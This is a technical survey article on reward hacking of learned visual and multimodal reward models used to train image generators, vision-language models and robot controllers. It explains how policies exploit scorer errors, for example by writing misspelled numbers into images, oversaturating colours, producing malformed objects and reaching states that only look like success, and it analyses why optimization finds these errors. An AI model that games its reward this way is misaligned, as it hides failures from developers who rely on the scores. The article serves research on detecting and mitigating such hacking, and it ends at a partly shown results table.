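# Reward hacking of learned visual and multimodal reward models

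## How learned visual scorers are used to train policies

Reward hacking of visual reward models is a failure of reinforcement learning on images, video and robot camera footage. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs gets a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. No one has a formula for judging whether a picture is good or whether camera footage shows a properly opened drawer, so developers train a second neural network, called the reward model or scorer, to assign the reward. The scorer only approximates what its developers want, so the model being trained can drift toward bad outputs that score well. Image generators produce garish or malformed pictures, video generators produce clips with less motion, and robots reach positions that only look like success.

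Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected pairs of generated images, one clean and one with visible defects, and ran existing scorers on both. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the clean image got 0.2272 from HPS, a network that predicts which image people would choose. It got 0.9 from the object detector Grounding DINO and 0.60 from ORM, a model that checks an image against its prompt. The defective image got higher scores from HPS (0.2896) and ORM (1.0) and the same score from Grounding DINO (0.9).

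Suppose the policy, the image generator being trained, had produced both pictures. At each training step, the policy samples several images for a prompt. The scorer rates each image, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring images more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With HPS as the scorer, the update would favour the defective handbag. The updated policy then samples new images and the cycle repeats. Hong and colleagues ran it for about 3,000 steps. The scorer usually stays frozen throughout, and no person rates images within the loop.

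### What the policies produce

Most current image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image or video over many small denoising steps. The prompt guides every step, and the scorer receives the finished image or video.

Robot controllers can work the same way but generate motor commands instead of pixels. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller with a 251.7-million-parameter denoiser that takes the current observations and generates a short sequence of arm movements. The scorer receives the instruction and camera frames of what happened. An image generator sets every pixel of the scorer's input directly, while a robot can change that input only by moving itself and the things in front of the camera.

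Language models that answer questions about images are also policies, but they output text, and the reward is for the answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and describes reward hacking in them as underexplored compared with reward hacking in text-only models. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model can guess it from the wording of the question and make up a description of the image to go with it. Some scorers target these made-up descriptions. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) describes a small scorer that rates parts of an answer for hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support.

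### The scorers and what they learned from

Many image scorers are based on CLIP, an OpenAI network with one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and text match. An image that matches its caption may still not please viewers. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that unmodified CLIP agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs in one test set of human choices, while random guessing would get 50%.

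The simplest way to improve on this is to keep CLIP's image vector and fit a linear function on top. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted one to people's 1-to-10 ratings of generated images, logos and photographs. Larger networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to him. The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive image can score well even if it doesn't match the prompt. Schuhmann built the predictor to filter training data for image generators, and others later used it as a reward.

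PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, all from 2023, adjust the encoders themselves to fit pairwise choices, each recording which of two images for the same prompt a person preferred. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users generated images for their own prompts and clicked on the better of two. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices, from 4,375 users. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from BLIP, another image-and-text network, and used 136,892 comparisons from annotators they recruited and trained. The HPSv2 dataset is the largest, with 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove style words from its users' prompts, because so many prompts named the same few artists and websites.

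All three scorers minimize what is in substance the same quantity, the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x^{w},c)-r(x^{l},c)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x^{w}$ the image the person chose, $x^{l}$ the one they rejected, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the scorer's predicted probability that a person picks $x^{w}$. If both images score the same, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen image scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

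The loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt. Training therefore ranks the images and roughly determines the gaps between their scores, but it doesn't set a zero point, so a score of 0.29 doesn't by itself mean that an image is good. Training also doesn't directly constrain the scores of images unlike any in the training pairs.

Object detectors provide a more literal reward. For prompts that specify a number of objects, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number requested and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the detector finds three or five, the reward is 0.75. Lighting, anatomy and style affect this reward only if they change what the detector finds.

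Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, have since taken over much of the scoring. One way to get a score from a VLM is to ask it a yes-or-no question and use the probability of the answer. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the prompt's text. *DEPICT* (2026) uses the same question, word for word, as part of its score. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead shows the VLM two images and uses the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other. Its VLMs have up to 26 billion parameters.

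Another design gives the VLM a small output layer that returns a score directly. HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, works this way. The paper *HPSv3* (2025) also extends HPSv2's dataset with real photographs and images from newer generators. However, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that fitting a VLM to preferences erodes its visual understanding, even when the starting model is strong.

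The 2023 scorers are still used. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore directly as a training objective, alongside a newer scorer trained on millions of votes from users of production models. It also studies rubric rewards, which break a preference into explicit criteria.

The traditional learned reward for robots is a success classifier, a network that estimates from camera images the probability that the robot has done the task. Progress models instead estimate how much of the task is complete. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score, either continuous or in five grades, did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while those trained on a learned success-or-failure label did much worse. The RoboReward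 models therefore give each whole episode one grade from 1 to 5.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it does not fulfil, or by cutting the video off early. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had over a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, including many real failures without progress labels. In a successful demonstration, the progress target rises from 0 to 1 with elapsed time. The model learns from failed attempts by comparing them with successes at the same task, and from videos played partly in reverse, which simulate a robot undoing its own work. Robometer predicts progress and a success probability for each frame. Luo and colleagues give it eight frames and use the success probability at the last one as the reward.

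Some robot rewards require no robot-specific training. *TOPReward* (2026) gives an off-the-shelf VLM a video and the statement that it shows the robot completing the task, then uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Policy-gradient methods, the standard tools of reinforcement learning, need to know how probable the policy made its own output. A diffusion model cannot readily supply that figure for a finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$; the action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. A single step draws from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes, so its probability is easy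 to calculate. The reward is zero until the last step and then equals the score of the finished image, $r(x_0,c)$. The direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ follows:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0,c)\right]$$

The update makes every step on the way to a high-scoring image more probable, in proportion to the score. The early steps that laid out the composition get the same credit as the late ones that refined the texture. The update uses only the scorer's numerical output, so the scorer can be a black box. The alternative, which Xu and colleagues used with ImageReward, passes the derivative of the score back into the generator, so it needs a differentiable scorer.

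Flow models needed one more change because their sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, which leaves no intermediate choices to reinforce. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO method adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the drift to keep the distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. They also found that 10 denoising steps per image are enough during training, although the finished generator still uses 40. Luo and colleagues similarly treat the steps in their robot controller's five-step denoising chain as decisions.

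The "GRPO" in the name stands for group relative policy optimization, which came from language-model training. Older methods such as PPO train an additional network to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops it and compares samples with each other. For one prompt the policy generates $G$ images with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each image gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

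The update raises the probability of steps that led to a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing those probabilities. Four images with scores of 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.247, 0.249, 0.251 and 0.253 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the spread gives a trivial difference in score the same weight as a large one.

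*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this procedure as a single algorithm for both images and robot actions. The procedure has spread fast. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count over 200 papers in the work around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, on topics including video, image editing, speech and robot control.

### The KL penalty

Left to itself, this training pursues the score wherever it leads. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

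$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the trained policy and the original produce outputs with identical probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is weighted against the score. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each denoising step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions in which the trained and original networks push the image. Text models use the same objective, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes. The penalty keeps the policy near outputs like those it started with, where the scorer is assumed to be more reliable, but it does not measure the quality of those outputs.

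### Reward hacking, overoptimization and noise

The true objective $r^{*}$ is what the score $r$ is meant to stand for, such as human preference or task success. Reward hacking is raising $r$ by exploiting the scorer's errors, without a matching gain in $r^{*}$. Some authors use stricter criteria. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which optimizing the score must lower the true objective, and Liu and colleagues look for a decline in image quality or diversity. The strict version excludes a case that Luo and colleagues found, where a robot got better at its task and also performed it more often on the wrong object. The wider definition seems more useful because it includes this case, where part of the gain in score came from failed executions.

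Overoptimization is the stage of training in which the score still rises while the true objective falls. A policy can exploit its scorer from early on without ever entering that stage, as the robot did. Detecting either condition requires some measure of $r^{*}$ that does not come from the scorer. Luo and colleagues read task success from the simulator's internal state. Images have no such direct measure, so researchers use held-out metrics, which are measures of quality that played no part in the reward. Liu and colleagues track four.

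A scorer can also be noisy, which is a milder problem. Suppose $r = r^{*} + b(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages to zero for every image and $b(x)$ is error that depends on the image. Over many samples, the $\varepsilon$ terms in the policy gradient above cancel out, so they slow training without turning it in a wrong direction. The $b(x)$ terms remain because the policy controls $x$. A frozen network generally returns the same score each time for the same image, so all of its error belongs to $b(x)$. In practice, this error is more harmful when it goes along with a feature that the policy can reproduce on every prompt than when it scatters without pattern from prompt to prompt.

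Accuracy on a test set does not show whether a policy can exploit a scorer. HPSv2 agrees with human choices on 83.3% of its test pairs, while two people agree with each other on only 78.1%. ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time. Much of what counts as scorer error is therefore disagreement among people. Accuracy still matters, and Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a robot scorer's accuracy and the performance of the policies it trained. But an average over test pairs does not show whether the errors favor one kind of output. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, compared with CLIP, often picks the more attractive image, sometimes even when it is less faithful to the prompt. A policy that keeps whatever scores highest can exploit that bias on every prompt.

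## Why optimization finds the scorer's errors

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which shows which outputs gain when a policy trains on a flawed scorer. Fix a prompt, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces output $x$. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(x)$ that maximize

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

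and add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. It adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero:

$$r(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$, and collecting everything that does not depend on $x$ into one constant $Z$, gives

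$$\pi^{*}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one output scores 0.5 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at $1/\beta=2$ and 22,000 at $1/\beta=20$.

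Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. Control theorists derived it for KL costs in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). If the starting policy is a prior belief and the score is evidence that updates it, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proposes, then overrating an output gives false evidence for it.

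$1/\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes the score. When it is near zero, the policy barely changes, and as it grows without limit, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, so the Bradley–Terry loss's lack of a zero point does no harm here. Multiplying all scores by ten, however, has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which therefore acts like a smaller $\beta$ on prompts where the scores barely differ.

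### Weak and strong optimization

Now sort the outputs into classes, such as successes and several kinds of failure. Under the optimal policy, the share of class $c$ is

$$p(c)=p_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's outputs. When $1/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the formula becomes

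$$p(c)\approx p_{\text{ref}}(c)\left[1+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\left(\bar r_c-\bar r\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the mean score of the class and $\bar r$ is the mean score of all outputs. Under weak optimization, a class therefore grows exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. A class of failures can grow even if successes score higher, as long as it outscores the average output. That average may be low, because most of a mediocre policy's outputs may be very poor. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. A later section describes how Luo and colleagues tested it on robots.

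Under strong optimization, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a class's mean hardly matters. The policy comes to favour the class with the highest-scoring outputs, even if most outputs in that class score badly. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare, extremely high-scoring outputs can therefore reverse the direction in which a behaviour changes as $1/\beta$ increases.

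An invented example shows both regimes. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are successes that score 0.7, 10% are failures that resemble successes (look-alikes) and score 0.6, and 70% are plain failures that score 0.1. The mean score is 0.27, which is below the scores of both successes and look-alikes. The table gives the optimal policy at several optimization strengths, first for these scores and then for a worse scorer that gives look-alikes 0.8.

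| $1/\beta$ | Successes (look-alikes score 0.6) | Look-alikes | Mean score | Successes (look-alikes score 0.8) | Look-alikes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 0.27 | 20% | 10% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 0.43 | 38% | 23% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 0.61 | 50% | 41% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 84% | 15% | 0.68 | 42% | 57% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 94% | 6% | 0.69 | 21% | 79% | 0.78 |

With the better scorer, the share of look-alikes rises from 10% to 17% at $1/\beta=2$, while the share of successes doubles. Both gain share from the plain failures. The scorer ranks every success above every look-alike, and the success rate is improving, so a developer would see no warning in either measure. The look-alikes' share peaks just before $1/\beta=5$, when the policy's mean score reaches their score of 0.6, and then falls as successes replace them.

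With the worse scorer, training looks much the same at first. The success rate climbs to about 50%, then begins to fall once the mean score passes 0.7, because successful outputs now score below average. Overoptimization begins at that point, with $1/\beta$ slightly above 5. Just beyond $1/\beta=20$, the policy succeeds less often than it did before training. The mean score rises throughout, so it does not reveal the decline.

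Hacking can therefore increase while the success rate rises, and that rise does not show which of the two scorers is in use. More optimization would eventually remove the look-alikes under the better scorer but make them dominant under the worse one.

### Distribution shift

The example does not explain why a scorer would overrate failures. Some errors come from the people who labeled the training data, who may, for example, prefer attractive images to faithful ones. Others arise because training the policy shifts its outputs away from the kind the scorer was trained on.

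Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited human comparisons of the starting policy's outputs do not necessarily prevent optimization from finding the scorer's errors. If the scorer cannot represent human judgment exactly, fitting selects the parameters that match it best on those outputs. After some training, the policy produces different outputs, for which other parameters would fit better. More comparisons from the starting policy only make the estimate of the old parameters more precise.

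They illustrate this with a policy that chooses points in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface, and the scorer is a network with only four hidden units. The scorer initially ranked the policy's choices well, but its accuracy fell quickly as those choices shifted. The true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the scorer on the same labels, with more weight on points the current policy was likely to choose, made it more accurate there and let the policy improve again. Because the labels and the size of the network had not changed, this is good evidence that the shift in the policy's choices caused the decline.

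Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained simulated self-driving cars to raise average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. The cars learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left everyone on the ramps stuck. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from ordinary traffic would not have revealed the flaw.

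For image scorers, some of this gap exists before reinforcement learning begins. PickScore learned from images made by 2023 generators, and developers now use it to score images from much newer ones. Reinforcement learning widens the gap towards images the scorer overrates, because it favours whatever scores highly.

### Low average error does not ensure a good policy

How much damage can a shift do to a scorer that is accurate on its training data? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit:

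$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-r^{*}\right]\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(r-r^{*})^2\right]}$$

$D$ is the distribution of outputs the scorer was trained on. The first factor grows with the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, which becomes large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare in $D$. The second factor is the scorer's typical error on $D$. The theorem assumes that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the divergence is finite, and that everything the policy produces has some chance of appearing in the training data. Without that last condition, accuracy on the training data guarantees nothing about the policy's new outputs.

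A variation on the example shows how large the first factor can get. In this version, there are no look-alikes, and 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs are failures that deserve 0.1 but score 1.0. The scorer is right about everything else, so its average error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.0009, and its root-mean-square error is 0.028. A developer who inspected 500 random outputs would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the overrated ones.

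At $1/\beta=10$, the optimal policy succeeds 90% of the time and produces the overrated failure 9% of the time. At $1/\beta=20$, it succeeds only 33% of the time and produces the failure 67% of the time. The first factor in the bound is then about 21, so the bound allows the scorer to overrate the policy by up to 0.60 on average. The actual average is also 0.60, so the bound is nearly exact in the worst case.

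*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a scorer can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy under the true objective. Luo and colleagues cite the result as a reason not to judge a scorer by its prediction error alone.

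Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a simple model in which the conditions for such a failure are explicit. The starting policy produces bad outputs with a small probability $\epsilon$, and the scorer rates them above the good output by a margin $\gamma$. The scorer's average error is proportional to $\epsilon$, so it can be as small as one likes. Yet bad outputs become the majority once

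$$\frac{1}{\beta} > \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

When the margin is 0.3 and 0.1% of outputs are bad, the threshold is 23. If bad outputs are ten times rarer, it rises only to 31. Rarity therefore protects a policy much less than it might seem to, because the threshold grows only logarithmically as bad outputs become rarer.

The same work also proves an upper bound on regret for policies that reach the exact optimum. The bound is $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance of the scorer's error on a set of checked outputs, times a coverage factor. That factor is large if the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on the path between them often produces outputs that are rare in the checked set. It is therefore most useful to check a scorer on the outputs that optimization will favour, and a sample from the starting policy may contain very few of these.

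The size of the largest errors matters too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under, say, a normal distribution. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence and doing no better on the true objective. It only has to produce an enormously overrated output very rarely. If errors are thin-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves true quality, without limit if quality is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably violate the independence assumption.

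The heavy-tailed case can't occur when the scorer has a maximum score. Many visual scorers do, because they return a probability or a cosine similarity. But the scores in the examples above all lie between 0 and 1, and look-alikes still reached 79%.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible policy for a given penalty. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) explains why diffusion and flow models can miss it even when training succeeds. The usual penalty compares the trained and original denoising steps from the same starting noise. Training can therefore reweight the images reachable from each noise pattern, but it cannot make the patterns that tend to lead to high-scoring images more common. If the sampler adds no further noise, each pattern leads to exactly one image, and the optimum under this penalty is to leave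 the model unchanged.

A particular noise schedule provably removes the problem by making the final image independent of the starting noise. That schedule requires infinite noise at the very start, which makes it numerically unstable, so practitioners use others. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) shows that when the images follow a normal distribution, none of those alternatives matches the formula exactly. They shift the average output too little and leave too much variety. For image generators, the formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which outputs become more likely than for predicting the size of the change.

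Training can also take a different route to the optimum from the one in the table. Under the formula, the share of the highest-scoring output rises with every increase in $1/\beta$. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which ordinary policy-gradient training makes the best outputs exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises at every step. The starting policy gives those outputs a probability of at least one in six. Recovery can take exponentially many steps, with or without a KL penalty and even when the gradients are exact. Stopping a run early therefore does not necessarily yield the policy that the formula gives for a smaller $1/\beta$.

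The formula's largest omission is how a network can learn behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. The formula only multiplies starting probabilities, so with scores between 0 and 1, an output with a starting probability of one in a trillion needs a $1/\beta$ of about 28 or more to become common. A neural network can make such an output common in smaller steps, because all its outputs depend on the same parameters. An update that rewards slightly oversaturated images can make images for many prompts more saturated. The next batch, sampled from the updated policy, then includes images more saturated than any in the previous batch.

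Luo and colleagues therefore call the formula a first-order description of full fine-tuning, which "also creates new behavior". Such new behavior limits any forecast based on a sample of existing outputs. *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing policies to predict the results of reinforcement learning, notes that its error estimate can fail badly when the trained policy sometimes produces a rare exploit missing from the sample.

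## What image generators produce when they exploit a scorer

Black and colleagues reported two early cases in 2023, after training the image generator Stable Diffusion on several rewards. In one case, the reward was for matching the prompt. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, wrote a short description of each image, and a text-comparison measure called BERTScore rated how close its meaning was to the prompt's. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write a rough version of the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

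### Why written words raise a score

LLaVA processes images with CLIP's image encoder. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, and words in a picture often name what it shows, as on a book cover or a shop sign, so reading them probably helped with the matching. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes how the resulting encoder mixes object recognition with reading, so a written word can override what the image shows.

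OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) traced this mixing to single units inside CLIP. One unit responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering that unit. They called such tricks typographic attacks and found that even handwriting in a photograph often worked.

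The vector that scorers use also encodes words written in the image. *Dyslexify* (2025) overlaid wrong labels on photographs, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's final layer identified the overlaid word more than 99% of the time. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five CLIP models on four sets of images containing a misleading word. The models gave the written word as their answer for 31% to 53% of the images, depending on the model and the set. Larger models were not reliably better. Suppressing text information in a few attention heads cut the rate for one model from 42% to 14%, but a similar change to the image encoders of recent VLMs raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points. A VLM scorer also can't ignore all writing, because some prompts ask for a sign or a poster.

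The generator only had to produce a few samples with lettering that scored higher than the rest, and the misspelling suggests that lettering loosely resembling the number was enough.

### A formula that ended in noise

The second case used JPEG file size as the scorer rather than a learned model. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded the generator for producing images with larger JPEG files. JPEG compresses smooth areas well but fine, irregular detail poorly. The generator first added sharp edges and texture, then produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content.

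The noise images really did have large files, so the reward contained no error. The failure came from what the formula left out, since it had no term for showing what the prompt asked for. More training data might stop LLaVA from mistaking lettering for animals, but no amount of data would change the file-size result. Fixing that takes another term in the reward or a limit on training. Learned scorers can have both faults at once, misjudging some images and leaving out some of what people want. (High-frequency noise can also come from training on a scorer's gradient, which the next section covers.)

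Black and colleagues report that training on any of the rewards they tried eventually destroyed the image content. They used no KL penalty, and they chose by eye the last version of each model before it deteriorated to produce their sample images. In a separate run, they trained with ImageReward on four prompts and used the LAION aesthetic predictor as a held-out metric. The aesthetic score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored images.

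When Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that described animals doing human activities, such as a bear washing dishes, the images matched the prompts better as training went on but also became more cartoon-like. This change in style looks like hacking but probably isn't. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data had more drawings than photographs of such scenes. If so, most of the successful images available to reinforce were drawings, and training reinforced their style too. Some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", never succeeded before training and improved only because the generator learned from other prompts.

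### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues made a more systematic comparison. They trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it. They used HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM as separate rewards, and also combined HPS with Grounding DINO. During training they tracked eight metrics, including the three scorers.

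Training on each reward mostly raised that reward's own score and those of similar scorers. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the image contained the right objects and matched the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the trained score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a network that rates image quality. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains. The HPS run was the least stable, and its metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of roughly 3,000.

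A fall in one learned score may reflect errors in that score rather than worse images. PickScore provides stronger evidence because, like HPS, it was trained on human choices, so it should have risen if HPS training had made images more appealing to people. It showed no consistent upward trend under any of the rewards, and neither did VQAScore or UnifiedReward, a VLM that rates both quality and the match with the prompt.

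The images differed by reward. HPS training led to vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and then to oversaturated pictures in which objects were less accurate and worse placed. Adding Grounding DINO did not remove the saturation. Grounding DINO or ORM alone led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. This fits how these scorers work, since background and lighting add nothing to the reward once the object is easy to recognize. Training on UnifiedReward, by contrast, can make images darker, as a later section describes.

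Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines of the same object, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Testing scorers on malformed objects

To find out why no reward prevented these defects, Hong and colleagues tested scorers on 202 pairs of clean and defective images, including the handbag pair described earlier. A scorer got 1 point for rating the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

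| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
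| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than chance on this test, while MANIQA and the aesthetic score are somewhat worse than chance.

Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in over 70% of the pairs. These ties affect training because GRPO doesn't penalize a defect that leaves the score unchanged. The defect spreads if it comes with something that raises the score, such as a more easily detected object. When a scorer rates defective images higher, training favors the defects directly. Both processes produce malformed objects, which may be why Hong and colleagues saw them under every reward.

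### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table is Hong and colleagues' own scorer, which they designed to be added to an existing reward. It is an unmodified 7-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, with a carefully chosen question. The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

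Hong and colleagues improved the question automatically, using about 200 generated images labelled as clean or defective. In each round, the VLM answers the current questions about the images, and a language model proposes reasons for a sample of the wrong answers and uses them to rewrite the question. The next round starts with the versions that give the correct labels the highest probability. One resulting question includes instructions for the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

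On the handbag pair, ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.79 and the defective one 0.44. Its accuracy was 0.80, but it had an advantage over the other scorers because Hong and colleagues tuned its question on images of this kind. Training a generator on it is a better test.

The evaluation used WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, an image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rates each image on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the overall score.

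| Janus-Pro version and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.3587 |
| 1B, HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.3799 |
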